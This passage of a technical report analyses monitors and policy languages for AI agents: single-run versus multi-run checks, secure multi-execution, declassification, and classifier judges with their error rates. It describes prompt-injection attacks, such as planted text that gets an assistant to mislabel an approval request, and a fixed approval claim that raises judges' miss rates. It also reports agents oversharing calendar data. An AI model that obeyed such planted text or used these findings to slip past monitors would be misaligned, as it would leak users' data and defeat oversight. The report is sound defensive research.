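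Time limits cause no such problem when they restrict a permission. Dogwood can require that someone approved a transfer within the last hour. When the hour ends, no rule has been broken, and the monitor only has to refuse the next transfer. Where possible, a company should therefore make a requirement a condition for payment rather than a duty that follows it. "No payment without a prior confirmation" is easy to enforce, but it doesn't work if the confirmation must include the bank's receipt number, which the bank issues only after payment.

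### Actions that can be staged and undone

Some actions stay reversible for a while after the agent proposes them. If an email system holds outgoing messages for ten minutes, a monitor can cancel them before they are sent. If a bank collects payments and executes them in the evening, the monitor can remove unconfirmed ones before then. Either arrangement gives the monitor some of the power of an edit automaton.

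Tether runs a coding agent's commands in a disposable file-system layer, so a monitor can discard all of a command's changes if the policy forbids any of them. Sistla and colleagues use this layer because running a command directly to see what it does could cause the damage the monitor should prevent. Suppose a script changes ten files and the policy forbids the last change. Tether discards all ten changes, whereas a gate that decided on each change separately would leave the first nine in place.

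The same method could enforce a rule such as "a script that changes the price list also updates the change log". The monitor waits until the script has finished, then checks for both changes before making either permanent. It has to wait because a gate that sees only the first change can't determine whether the second will follow.

Network requests are harder to stage. Tether's proxy can hold a request while the monitor checks it, but a script that needs the website's response can't continue until the proxy forwards the request. After that, Tether can still discard the script's changes to files, but it can't recall data the website has received.

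For an email assistant, staging works best at the end of a task. If Dana asks the assistant to summarize a document and send the summary to Amir, the assistant can finish without Amir's reply, so the monitor can hold the email until it has seen the whole run. If the task is to negotiate a delivery date with the vendor, the monitor can't hold the emails that long, because each one has to go out before the next step can begin.

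### When the supplied facts are wrong

Ray's theorem assumes the outside facts are correct, but for Rule 5 they come from a classifier that can be wrong (a later section covers such classifiers). The gate enforces the rule exactly as the classifier applies it, which may not be what the company intended.

If the merger plan is mislabeled "public", the gate is no longer sound for Rule 2, because the assistant can read the plan and then email an outsider. Mislabeling the lunch menu "confidential" makes the gate no longer transparent, because it blocks harmless emails after the assistant has read the menu. Hamlen and colleagues distinguish a monitor that can't observe an event from one that lacks the computing power to judge it, and a better algorithm can help only with the second problem.

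Errors also last longer under rules that depend on history. A wrong entry in the list for Rule 1 affects only emails to that address, but one wrong label under Rule 2 can block all external email for the rest of the session. If the system mislabels one in a hundred harmless files as confidential, and the errors are independent, an assistant that reads fifty of them has about a 40% chance of being blocked from sending external email.

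## Rules that can be checked only by comparing runs

A monitor that has the necessary facts can enforce Rules 1, 2 and 3 on a single run. Rule 4 requires that the meeting times the assistant offers not depend on why a slot is busy. It is harder to enforce because it also concerns what the assistant would have offered if the reason had been different.

### Two calendars with the same free slots

Suppose a vendor asks Dana's assistant for a meeting next week. Here are two versions of her calendar and the assistant's reply to each:

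| | Calendar A | Calendar B |
|---|---|---|
| Monday at ten | team meeting | confidential interview |
| Tuesday at ten | free | free |
| Wednesday at ten | free | free |
| The assistant offers | Tuesday | Wednesday |

Each reply is acceptable on its own because it offers a free slot and mentions nothing confidential. But the two calendars have the same free slots, so unless the assistant chooses at random, only the reason for Monday's busy block can explain the different offers. A vendor who knows how the assistant behaves can tell from "Wednesday" that Dana has an interview.

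*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the general theory of such rules. A hyperproperty allows or forbids a whole system, meaning the set of all runs it could produce, whereas an ordinary rule allows or forbids individual runs. Some hyperproperties resemble safety properties, in that a finite number of unfinished runs can prove a violation and no further runs can repair it. If *k* runs are always enough to prove a violation, the rule is called *k*-safety. Rule 4 is 2-safety because two runs like the ones above prove a violation. An ordinary safety property is 1-safety.

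For other hyperproperties, no finite set of observations can prove a violation. One example from Clarkson and Schneider is a limit on the average response time over all runs. However slow the runs observed so far, enough fast ones could still bring the average under the limit.

A rule about several runs can also be easier to enforce than Rule 4. Suppose a password has three parts, and the assistant must never reveal all three, even in separate sessions. A monitor with one log for all sessions can block the last part. A shared log helps much less with Rule 4, because the second run needed for comparison may never happen. Dana has only one calendar each week, and the same pattern of free slots rarely comes up again with a different reason.

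Pandey and colleagues write the rule as a condition on every pair of runs *r* and *r′*. In the notation of the example:

request(*r*) = request(*r′*) and free(*r*) = free(*r′*) ⇒ offer(*r*) = offer(*r′*)

In the general version, "free" can be any view of the data that the assistant's purpose allows its messages to depend on, and "offer" covers the parts of the message that matter to the policy. For the calendar, those are the slots, any reason given, the level of detail and the recipient. *Very Static Enforcement of Dynamic Policies* (van Delft, Hunt and Sands, 2015) describes the same idea as a limit on what an observer may learn. The policy sorts inputs into groups, and an observer must not be able to tell apart inputs in the same group. The vendor may learn that Dana's calendar is in the group with Tuesday and Wednesday free, but not which calendar in that group is hers.

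A formal language can express Rule 4. Standard temporal logics refer to one run at a time, but *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) introduces two logics, HyperLTL and HyperCTL*, whose formulas can begin "for all runs *r* and *r′*". Cedar evaluates one request and Dogwood evaluates one session's log, so neither can express the rule as it stands.

### Why one run is not enough

Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor which sees one run at a time and never blocks a compliant run can't detect any violation of Rule 4. The proof is short:

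1. Only a pair of runs can violate Rule 4, by having the same request and free slots but different offers.
2. A run always makes the same offer as itself. An assistant that could produce only this one run would therefore comply with the rule.
3. So every run is compliant when judged alone.
4. A monitor that never blocks a compliant run therefore blocks nothing.

The argument doesn't depend on the monitor's policy language, computing power or facts, because step 2 is true however much the monitor's log contains. The theorem does require the assistant to have some choice, because if every permitted reply to a given set of free slots were the same, no pair of permitted runs could violate the rule.

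The theorem's most important premise is that the monitor "never blocks a compliant run". For Rules 1 to 3 this is a demanding but sensible standard, and Ray's transparent gates meet it. For Rule 4 it means "never blocks anything", since every run is compliant alone. Suppose the assistant's written reasoning includes "Dana has an interview on Monday, so I'll offer Wednesday". A sensible monitor would block that offer. By the theorem's definition this is a false alarm, because an assistant could write that sentence and still offer Wednesday for every calendar. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out useful single-run monitors, but any such monitor will block some runs that are compliant alone. The remaining question is how many runs it will block and what is lost by blocking them.

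Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, measures this trade-off by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of violating runs that a monitor blocks and the share of compliant runs that it allows. Guessing scores 50%. For any monitor that sees one run:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV

The total variation distance (TV) measures how different the two kinds of runs look to the monitor. It is 0 if they look exactly alike and 1 if no run of one kind could look like a run of the other.

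Suppose Dana has an interview in half of all weeks. A compliant assistant chooses between Tuesday and Wednesday by coin toss, while a leaking one offers Wednesday exactly when Dana has an interview. Both offer each day half the time, so a monitor that checks only the offers can't exceed 50% balanced accuracy. A monitor looking for this particular leak can also check whether Dana has an interview and block every run that fits the pattern. It then blocks all the leaking assistant's offers and half of the compliant assistant's, for a balanced accuracy of 75%, the maximum in this case, where TV is ½.

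### What the false alarms cost

A system can enforce Rule 4 from a single run by blocking every message to an outsider once the assistant has read the calendar. This prevents messages to outsiders from leaking anything about the calendar, but the assistant also can't offer the vendor a time, so the scheduling service is lost. It can still write to outsiders about other matters before it opens the calendar. Costa and colleagues rejected noninterference as a goal for FIDES because of this kind of lost functionality.

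The company could use a narrower, much less burdensome rule that requires the assistant to offer the earliest free slot in the period the vendor asked for, in fixed wording. This rule can be checked on a single run. The host can compute the earliest slot from a list of free times and pass it to Cedar, which only has to check that the assistant's offer matches. The rule would block an assistant that always offers the latest free slot, even though that assistant complies with Rule 4. This false alarm does little harm because the assistant can correct its offer and try again.

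This works because the new rule leaves the assistant no choice that could depend on the reason. Pandey and colleagues prove more generally that single-run monitoring suffices when the other rules already fix everything that matters in the message. But the assistant can no longer judge which slot would suit Dana best. It could also still leak the reason by staying silent or replying late when there is an interview, since a monitor can refuse an offer but can't force the assistant to make one.

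### Six guardrails and nine judges

Pandey and colleagues compared six designs for guarding agents against eight classes of failure. The classes include actions outside the user's task, prohibited flows of labeled data, disclosures that are each within the user's consent but together exceed it, and violations like that of Rule 4. Three of the designs have not been discussed earlier in this report. Task Shield checks each action against the user's task, while RTBAS and SAFEFLOW track labels.

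| Design | What it observes | Classes covered |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each call by a person | the current call | 0 |
| Task Shield | the action and the user's goal | 1 |
| RTBAS | labels and dependencies | 3 |
| CaMeL | flows of data and control | 5 |
| FIDES | labels | 7 |
| SAFEFLOW | labels and provenance | 7 |

All six designs miss violations of Rule 4. The survey's main finding is that none of them compares runs, and the misses follow from that by the theorem. The researchers read the published designs but didn't run the software. They placed each design on a scale of what monitors can observe and credited it with everything at that level and below, so the scores are rough. FIDES gets credit for limiting total disclosure, though its labels don't count answers. The zero for human approval is hard to believe, since a person may well refuse to approve an email to a stranger.

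The researchers then used nine language models as monitors. They wrote ten versions of the scheduling leak and ran each three times, for 30 tests per model. When the models checked one action at a time, eight never blocked anything in the leaking runs. The ninth, Kimi K2.6, blocked an action in 3 of the 30 tests, but also in 1 of 30 harmless tests, so those blocks probably reflected general caution. All nine always blocked an obvious attack, an email forwarded to an outsider. When the researchers gave the same models both runs together, eight flagged the leak in all 30 tests and Llama 4 Maverick flagged it in 17.

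The models had little chance of finding the leak by checking one action at a time, because no action in either run was wrong on its own. The results for pairs don't show whether the models can tell leaks from harmless pairs. The published table includes no harmless pairs, so a model that flagged every pair would also have scored 30 out of 30.

Xu's experiments fill this gap, because they include harmless cases. In them, an assistant tells a user one item from the user's record, such as a delivery address. In the leaking version it gives another customer's item instead. Xu chose the two values at random from the same list, so nothing in a single conversation could reveal which was which. Average balanced accuracy across the models tested was:

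| What the model received | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% |
| One run, with instructions to imagine a second and compare | 50.4% |
| Two real runs, without a rule for comparing them | 65.8% |
| Two real runs and an explicit rule | 90.0% |

Having the models imagine the second run didn't help because they usually repeated the value they had already seen. Their guesses matched the true second run only 1.2% of the time. For Rule 4, ordinary code can check whether two offers name the same slot, so the host wouldn't need a language model for the comparison.

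### Tests of live agents

The most striking result in the study by Pandey and colleagues concerns a rule that can be checked within a single run. In 22 of 60 runs of a calendar task, an agent based on Qwen3-30B, a small open model, disclosed more in total than the user had agreed to, although each disclosure was permitted on its own. With a guard that checked each action against the user's purpose, this still happened in 20 of 60 runs, and the difference could easily be chance. With a guard that added up the disclosures, it never happened, and the guard blocked none of 120 harmless runs. An agent based on Gemma 4 never exceeded the agreed total, even without a guard.

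Each of these failures happened within one run, so a monitor that remembers earlier disclosures can prevent it. The experiment is therefore good evidence for counting rules like those in Dogwood, but it provides none about Rule 4.

The researchers also audited Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two of the three tests again concerned failures that show up in a single run. The model never obeyed a planted instruction to forward its output, and it never shared more of the calendar than the user allowed. With only ten runs per test, the true failure rate could be as high as 26% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval).

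The third test did compare runs. It kept the free slots the same and changed the hidden reason, as in Dana's two calendars. The researchers found no leak in 80 trials, which puts the upper limit on the leak rate at 3.7%. Their first analysis had reported a leak that persisted across repetitions, but when they read the replies, they found that the model had offered the same slots for both reasons. The script had detected a difference in wording, which they decided not to count as a leak.

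That decision fits a policy about slots. But if the wording of the replies varied consistently with the reason, a vendor who received enough of them might have learned something about the reason. The audit supports the claim that this model's choice of slots didn't depend on the reason in these scenarios. It doesn't cover an attacker who plants an instruction to encode the reason in the offer.

### When the agent chooses at random

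A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so two runs can differ even if their inputs are identical. An assistant that picks at random between Tuesday and Wednesday reveals nothing about Monday, yet two of its runs may break Rule 4 as written. Pandey and colleagues therefore propose a version for random agents. It requires the probability of each offer, given the request and the free slots, to be the same whatever the reason.

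When runs vary randomly, a single pair cannot prove a violation, because chance might explain the difference. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) makes the same point about agent tests whose results should not depend on irrelevant details of the test environment. Two runs can prove that a detail mattered if the server is deterministic, but if it has randomness, the effect has to be larger than the variation between identical runs.

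Small effects take many runs to detect. Suppose the assistant offers Wednesday 50% of the time when Monday holds a team meeting and 60% of the time when it holds an interview. A standard statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate needs about 385 runs on each calendar for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a difference of one percentage point, it needs about 39,000 runs on each. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs required, and Xu proves that this growth is unavoidable. Pandey and colleagues show that no finite number of runs can give certainty for every possible agent.

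An auditor can run an assistant hundreds of times before a company deploys it, but a monitor that has to answer a vendor within seconds doesn't have time for that. If it made one extra run per email, it would detect only strong dependence. *PACE* (2026), a system that limits what agents can do through their tools, uses a probabilistic form of noninterference as a standard to measure against and doesn't claim to guarantee it.

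The auditor also has to decide what to compare. Blocking whenever two replies differ at all is useless for free text, because a model rarely writes the same email twice. Setting the model's temperature to zero makes it always pick the most likely next word, but this helps only partly because, as Xu notes, the way a server batches requests and rounds numbers can also change the response.

Comparing only the offered slot avoids this problem but misses leaks elsewhere in the message, such as the remark "Monday will be a big day". In Xu's tests, monitors that compared only the requested item caught 99.7% of leaks in that item but only 1.4% of leaks in passing remarks. Monitors that compared everything caught 90.4% of leaks in passing remarks but also flagged 75.7% of harmless cases.

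### One run for each label

To compare runs, the host has to run the assistant a second time on a calendar without the reasons. It can then send the offer from that second run without comparing the two. Devriese and Piessens, in *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution*, turned this idea into a general method that runs a program once for each security label.

With two labels, the public run gets the real public inputs and a default value in place of anything confidential. The confidential run gets everything. Each run's outputs take effect only if they carry that run's own label. Here is how this would work with calendar B and an assistant that also keeps private notes for Dana:

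| | Public run | Confidential run |
|---|---|---|
| What it reads for Monday | "busy" | "confidential interview" |
| What it tries to send the vendor | Tuesday | Wednesday |
| What it tries to add to Dana's notes | "Busy on Monday" | "Prepare for the interview" |
| What takes effect | the email | the note |

With calendar A, the public run would read the same input. A deterministic assistant would therefore offer Tuesday in both cases, even if a planted instruction told it to encode the reason in the offer. Strict noninterference would also hide which slots are free, because that information comes from a confidential calendar. The host has to release it deliberately, and Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, in *Secure Multi-Execution*, extend the method to allow such releases.

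Devriese and Piessens prove, for a simple deterministic programming language, that every program satisfies noninterference under the method, and that if the public run always has priority, even the timing of its outputs reveals nothing secret. They also prove that a program that already satisfied noninterference produces the same outputs as before, as long as it finishes. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the method withholds the reason from the run that writes the offer, so it doesn't have to determine, as a monitor does, whether the offer depended on the reason.

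### What multi-execution costs an agent

In tests on JavaScript programs with two labels, running one copy after the other at least doubled the running time of most programs. Running both copies at once on two processor cores added only 2% to 25% to the running time but used 50% to 100% more memory. For an agent, the main overhead would be a second set of model calls, though the two runs could largely proceed in parallel.

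Tool calls that both change something and return a result shouldn't be repeated in every run, because a company doesn't want to send the same email twice. In the scheme that Devriese and Piessens describe, the call happens once, in the run for its label, and the more confidential run reuses the result. If the public run emails the vendor, the confidential run gets a copy of the reply. But if the confidential run reads about the interview and tries to look up the candidate on a public website, it waits forever for the result, because the public run never makes that request. Blocking the request is correct, since the website's owner could learn of Dana's interest, but an agent would need an error message to continue.

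Randomness causes a different problem, because the two runs can make different choices. The public run might offer the vendor Tuesday while the confidential run writes "offered Wednesday" in Dana's notes. The email still leaks nothing, because the run that wrote it never had the reason. However, the proof that compliant programs behave as before assumes a deterministic program, so it doesn't apply here. The host could avoid this mistake by finishing the public run first and showing its email to the confidential run. Devriese and Piessens expect the security guarantee to carry over to programs with randomness, but they leave the proof to others.

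The number of labels can become the largest source of overhead. If each of forty customers may see only their own data, an assistant that writes to them one at a time needs a public run for each customer. If it may write to any group of them, each of the about one trillion possible groups needs its own label. *Transparent IFC Enforcement* (Algehed and Flanagan, 2020) proves that no method can avoid this kind of growth in general if it treats the program as a black box, always guarantees noninterference and never changes a compliant program's behaviour. Their later paper, *Multi-Execution Lattices Fast and Slow* (2021), reduces the overhead in some cases by switching to a simpler set of labels.

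Rule 4 needs only two labels and often only one run. If the assistant has nothing private to write for Dana, the company can skip the confidential run and give the assistant a calendar tool that returns only "free" or "busy". The assistant then can't keep the hour before an interview clear unless Dana blocks that hour herself, but Rule 4 already forbids the assistant from keeping it clear on its own.

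## Exceptions and conditions that need judgment

Strict label rules forbid a lot of ordinary work unless they allow exceptions for deliberate releases of confidential data, such as a calendar tool that returns only "free" or "busy". Suppose a customer emails Dana's company to ask for a summary of their own account record. Rule 2 blocks the reply because the record is confidential, which makes the summary confidential too. Rule 3 also blocks it because the request came from an outsider and so counts as untrusted content. A label that lists permitted readers could include the customer, but the reply's label would no longer include them if the assistant had also read an internal staff note.

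Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, give older examples, such as a program that publishes the average salary and one that checks passwords. Noninterference forbids both because their output depends on secret data. Even a failed login reveals that the guess was wrong.

Systems that track labels therefore need two kinds of exception. Declassification releases confidential data, or something computed from it, to people its label excludes. Endorsement treats untrusted data as trusted. The reply to the customer needs both because the company has to release the summary and act on an outsider's request.

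### Four questions about a release

Sabelfeld and Sands sort such exceptions by what a system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens and when. For the customer's summary, the answers might be:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What? | the balance and open orders, but no staff notes |
| Who? | the customer whose record it is |
| Where? | only in the company's redaction tool |
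| When? | after the customer has logged in |

A policy that addresses only one of these questions can fail on another. In an example from Sabelfeld and Sands, a shop may reveal at most four digits of a credit card number per purchase. The policy doesn't specify who chooses the digits, so an attacker can ask for different ones each time and collect all 16 in four purchases.

Rule 4 contains a "what" policy, since it lets the assistant's offer reveal the free slots and nothing else. A definition called delimited release generalizes this. The program lists the expressions it may release. If two memory states have the same public data and give those expressions the same values, the program must produce the same public output from both. If the only listed expression is the average salary, an observer must not be able to distinguish salaries of $3,000 and $5,000 from two salaries of $4,000.

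The definition does not account for how hard it is to work backwards from a released value. Suppose a program is allowed to release a password's hash, a scrambled value that is hard to reverse. If no two passwords have the same hash, a program that releases the password itself also satisfies the definition, because any two states with equal hashes have equal passwords.

Delimited release is defined by comparing runs, so a monitor can't check it from a single run. The host can instead compute the permitted value in ordinary code and give the model only that value, as the calendar tool does.

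### Untrusted content must not decide what is released

Zdancewic and Myers proposed robust declassification in 2001 to address who controls the release of information. The system may release some information, but attackers must not be able to make it release more. As Sabelfeld and Sands restate it, if an attacker who only watches the system can't distinguish two secrets, an attacker who also interferes with it can't either.

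Rule 3 approximates this idea at run time. It blocks an email containing confidential data only if untrusted content influenced that email. The rule relies on recorded links, whereas the formal definition compares what different attackers could learn.

Robust declassification permits any leak that an attacker can't influence. An assistant that emailed a confidential merger plan to every vendor each morning would satisfy it, so a policy also needs to limit what the assistant may release.

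Endorsement can also go wrong. Suppose Dana asks her assistant to collect sealed offers for a delivery contract. Alice offers $10,000. Bob writes, "Our price is one dollar below the lowest other offer." The assistant has read both messages, so it records $9,999 as Bob's offer, and Bob wins without seeing Alice's price.

To prevent this, Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017) introduced a condition called transparent endorsement in *Nonmalleable Information Flow*, which forbids endorsing information that its provider could not have seen. The figure $9,999 depends on Alice's confidential offer, so the assistant must not accept it as Bob's. A monitor whose labels list permitted readers could approximate the condition by refusing any offer influenced by information the bidder isn't allowed to read.

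Nonmalleable information flow combines transparent endorsement with robust declassification. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm* (Kanniwadi and Myers, 2026) explains it with a similar auction, in which Bob sets his bid to Alice's plus one. A more restrictive confidentiality label on the bids makes the program there less secure. The label rules allow Alice's secret bid to flow into the field for Bob's bid if neither bidder may read that field, but forbid the flow if Bob may read it.

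Cecchetti and colleagues defined the condition by comparing four runs at a time. Kanniwadi and Myers replace this with a comparison of attackers. A "real" attacker can change untrusted data using secrets that the attacker can't read, as Bob does, and an "ideal" attacker can't. A program *p* is secure if every real attack has an equivalent ideal one:

for every real attacker *R* there is an ideal attacker *I* such that behaviour(*p*, *R*) ≈ behaviour(*p*, *I*)

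Behaviour includes what the program does and what the attacker learns. Kanniwadi and Myers also built a type system, a set of checks on a program's text, for a small programming language. They used a proof checker to prove that any attack on a program that passes these checks can be reproduced by an attacker who interacts only with the program's declassifications and endorsements. An auditor can then concentrate on those exceptions. The proof doesn't cover a language model, because its behaviour isn't written as a program in that language.

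### Approval requests written by the agent

Many systems ask a person to approve risky tool calls. When Dana approves an email, she endorses the call and declassifies the email's contents. She has the authority to do both, but whether the release is robust depends on who wrote the approval request.

Suppose the vendor's planted text contains instructions to attach the merger plan to an email and describe the email as a routine delivery confirmation. If the assistant writes the approval request, Dana reads that description and clicks "approve". The attacker has then decided what the company releases, although the log shows a genuine approval.

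The host can prevent this by using ordinary code to generate the approval request from the call's actual arguments. Dana should be able to see the address, the full text, every attachment and where the data came from. The host also has to tie her approval to those exact arguments, or the assistant could get one email approved and send another.

In AWS's Dogwood example of a one-time approval, a completed balance lookup stands in for the approval, and the rule doesn't compare the lookup's details with those of the transfer. If a company replaced the lookup with a real approval tool and left the rest unchanged, a hijacked agent could get approval for a $20 transfer and then send $5,000 to a different account. Dogwood can compare the amounts and accounts if the approval tool returns what the person approved.

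Even when a request is accurate, the user may miss a hidden meaning. If "Thursday" secretly means that a merger is planned, Dana sees only a harmless sentence. People also stop reading carefully when they get too many requests. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* warns that a monitor can cause this "approval fatigue" by passing the cases it can't decide to the user.

### Exceptions written as locks

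Paragon, an extension of the Java programming language, lets programmers write such exceptions into a policy. Broberg, van Delft and Sands, in *Paragon for Practical Programming with Information-Flow Control*, attach a policy to each variable that says who may receive its contents and under which conditions. The conditions are "locks", which are facts that the program can switch on and off. A policy for the customer's record might be:

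```
{ User c : SubjectOf(c, record), Redacted }
```

This lets the information flow to user `c` if the record is about `c` and the lock `Redacted` is open. The programmer can answer the "where" question by making `Redacted` private to the redaction code, so no other part of the program can open it. Paragon's compiler checks most of these flows before the program runs, and the program can test a lock at run time if its state isn't known in advance.

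Locks can also control when a release happens. In a poker program that Broberg and colleagues wrote as a test, each player's encryption key stays secret until the lock `EndGame` opens. The program must both encrypt and sign cards before they leave a player's computer, and each step has its own private lock. Jif, an earlier Java extension, has only one general `declassify` operation, so it can't distinguish the two steps.

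Paragon doesn't check that the redaction code removes the right passages. It also ignores open locks when it checks implicit flows, so a program that is allowed to copy a value still isn't allowed to reveal it by choosing between two messages.

### Exceptions written as implications

FLAFOL, a logic for authorization decisions, expresses exceptions as "if … then" statements about what someone believes. Hirsch, Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues, in *First-Order Logic for Flow-Limited Authorization*, use a web application that has to clean its users' input before putting it in a database. In slightly simplified notation, the endorsement is:

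```
System says[untrusted] DBInput(x)
  -> System says[trusted] DBInput(San(x))
```

If the system has untrusted input `x`, it treats the cleaned version, `San(x)`, as trusted. Declassification has the same form. If Bob has a secret document, he is willing to assert a particular redacted version publicly.

Each exception weakens the logic's general guarantee. Under FLAFOL's noninterference theorem, one belief can help prove another only if the first is allowed to influence the second. The theorem tracks people and labels, not individual statements. If an exception lets Bob publish one redacted document, the theorem no longer rules out influence from any of his other secret beliefs on his public ones, even though the exception covers only that document. Hirsch and colleagues chose this imprecision so that the theorem would hold for any exception someone might write.

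### What agent policy languages lack

Cedar and Dogwood have no labels of their own, so they have no operation for removing one. A `permit` rule or an `unless` condition can allow a call, but the host's code decides whether the data keeps its label. Cedar can restrict which tool makes a release, and Dogwood can require an earlier login. Neither language has a built-in way to express whose text influenced the request. For example, the principal in a Cedar request may be Dana even when an attacker's text caused the call.

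The Datalog version of Rule 3 can express more. An author could replace the rule that passes on the label "confidential" with these two:

```
Confidential(e) :- DependsOn(e, s), Confidential(s),
                   not Released(e).
Released(e) :- RedactorResult(e), not Untrusted(e).
```

The redaction tool's result then loses the label only if no untrusted content influenced it, which imitates robust declassification. The engine doesn't require this condition, so a policy without `not Untrusted(e)` is still valid, but it lets an attacker choose which record the tool summarizes.

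The customer's email is untrusted, so the policy also needs an endorsement. Trusted code could reduce the email to a record number, check that the number belongs to the authenticated sender, and mark only that number as trusted. The model must not read the raw email before it calls the redaction tool, or the full record before it writes the reply, because its output would inherit their labels. The exceptions therefore work only if components other than the model handle the raw data, as in FIDES.

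### A classifier inside the rule

Rule 5 forbids personal data in emails to unapproved recipients. A policy language can include this condition by calling a classifier, which is a program that sorts text into categories. FORGE's Datalog can call one as an outside function. In AgentCore, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026), the policy uses the classifier's result at the gateway, outside the agent's code. Part of Rule 5 could be:

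```
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"send_email",
  resource
)
when guardrails {
  BedrockGuardrails::SensitiveInformation(
    ["ACCOUNT_NUMBER"], [context.input.body]
  ).count() == 0
};
```

A second `permit` would cover approved recipients. The rule allows the email exactly when the classifier detects no account numbers. But the classifier may miss one, and account numbers are only one kind of personal data. For example, "Amir is off work after his operation" discloses health information without containing a number.

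Some classifiers return a score, and the policy author has to choose a threshold. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* shows a generated rule that blocks a request if its score for violence exceeds 0.2. Raising the threshold would block fewer harmless requests but miss a larger number of violent ones.

### The error frontier

A classifier's miss rate is the share of violations it allows, and its false-block rate is the share of harmless calls it blocks. Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result in statistics, to describe the best possible trade-off between the two.

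Suppose a classifier sorts emails into three groups:

| Score | Share of harmless emails | Share of violations |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 2% |
| Medium | 15% | 18% |
| High | 5% | 80% |

The best rule starts by blocking emails with the scores at which violations are most common relative to harmless emails. Blocking only high-scoring emails misses 20% of violations and wrongly blocks 5% of harmless emails. Blocking medium-scoring emails too misses only 2% of violations but wrongly blocks 20% of harmless emails. The monitor could miss exactly 5% of violations by blocking all high-scoring emails and a random five-sixths of medium-scoring ones, which would wrongly block 17.5% of harmless emails.

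These combinations lie on the error frontier, which gives the lowest false-block rate that any rule or combination of rules can achieve at each miss rate with the same information. More information can help, because a classifier that sees only the text of a command can't distinguish Dana's instruction from an identical one in a vendor's email. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of calls that were identical except for where the instruction came from. Given the source, a model with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorized call as riskier in about 97% of pairs, while a model with half a billion did no better than guessing.

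As with Tether's false alarms, low error rates can still mean that most blocks are mistakes. Suppose an assistant writes 1,000 emails, 10 of which violate Rule 5, and the classifier misses 2% of violations and wrongly blocks 5% of harmless emails. On average:

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 violations | 9.8 | 0.2 |
| 990 harmless emails | 49.5 | 940.5 |

Only about one in six blocked emails is a violation. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 10 violations gets through is 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

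### Twenty-three judges

These rates are far better than the ones Ray measured. He had 23 language models and dedicated safety classifiers judge 97 ordinary AgentDojo requests and 35 attackers' goals. Given one of each, the judges rated the attacker's goal as riskier 66% to 86% of the time (counting ties as half). The judges saw only the instructions, without the context of a real tool call, so the test is weak evidence of how well they would enforce Rule 5.

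Ray also tried to choose thresholds that would guarantee a maximum average miss rate. With a limit of 5%, the method chose thresholds that made every judge block everything. This probably reflects the small sample more than the quality of the judges. Ray used half of the 35 attacks, 17 or 18, to choose the threshold, and the standard method adds one imaginary miss as a precaution. Even a perfect judge would therefore have a calculated miss rate of at least 1/19, or 5.3%, which is above the limit.

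With a limit of 10%, Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, missed 1% of attacks but wrongly blocked 78% of ordinary requests. A larger sample might allow a better threshold, but a company that wants a guarantee must first collect many examples of violations.

Tests on live agents showed a similar trade-off. Ray ran a 7-billion-parameter agent on 949 attacked AgentDojo cases per condition. A strict judge reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of calls, and task success fell from 25% to 18%. A more lenient judge blocked 12% of calls, but 30 attacks still succeeded, and the drop from 45 could be due to chance.

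Blocking a call can lead to the success of an attack that would otherwise have failed. In a separate comparison of 389 cases, the lenient judge prevented 29 attacks, but 22 others succeeded only when it was present. Some of these differences may come from randomness in the agent, but they fit Ray's warning about relying on recordings of unmonitored agents.

### Error rates on text that an attacker wrote

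A classifier's error rate on ordinary emails applies to new emails only if they resemble the ones it was tested on. An attacker can look for unusual wording that the classifier handles badly. For example, planted text could tell the assistant to write an account number in words, or to add a sentence claiming that the customer agreed to release it.

Ray added a short claim of administrator approval to the text that 11 of the judges saw, without changing the underlying attacks or the correct answers. The miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight judges, and the change for the other three could be due to chance. Ray used a single fixed phrase, so a persistent attacker could probably find a more effective one.

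In the example of 1,000 emails, a 20-point increase would raise the miss rate from 2% to 22%. If attackers had shaped all 10 violations, the chance that at least one got through would rise from 18% to about 92%.

Ray gives a bound for this situation. Let *δ* be the risk that a run contains a violation, as guaranteed on ordinary text, *H* the number of calls in the run, and *η* the largest increase in the miss rate that an attacker can cause at any threshold. Then:

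risk under attack ≤ *δ* + *H* × *η*

For a run of 10 calls with *δ* = 5% and *η* = 20%, the right side is 205%, so the guarantee is lost. A stricter threshold can restore it only if *η* is below *δ*/*H*, which is 0.5 percentage points here. The company would also need to prove that no attack within the allowed budget does more damage than that. Testing a few attacks gives only a lower bound on *η*.

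If a classifier's verdict is enough to release confidential data, the release is also not robust, because an attacker can influence the verdict. Using the classifier only to add restrictions is safer. If Rule 3 blocks an email, a verdict of "no personal data" shouldn't override the block. Rule 3 then still applies when the classifier misses personal data, although the classifier never lets the email assistant do more than it otherwise could.

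### Bounding the risk from uncertain labels

A monitor can lose information if it turns each classifier score into yes or no before combining them. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* gives an example in which an agent tries to send data that depends on two messages. A classifier gives the first a 45% chance of mentioning a sensitive company and the second a 25% chance. With a threshold of 50%, the monitor treats both messages as harmless and lets the agent send the data. But the chance that at least one of them mentions a sensitive company could be as high as 70%.

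The paper's method keeps the probabilities and computes the worst case. It treats redaction as a declassification that can fail. In its main example, an agent redacts file A, combines it with file B and sends the result to an outsider. File A has a 90% chance of being sensitive, file B has a 20% chance, and redaction fails 10% of the time.

1. The redacted version of A is sensitive only if A was sensitive and the redaction failed. The chance of both is at most 10%, the smaller of 90% and 10%.
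2. The combined file is sensitive if either part is. The chance is highest when the two never happen together, which gives 10% + 20% = 30%.

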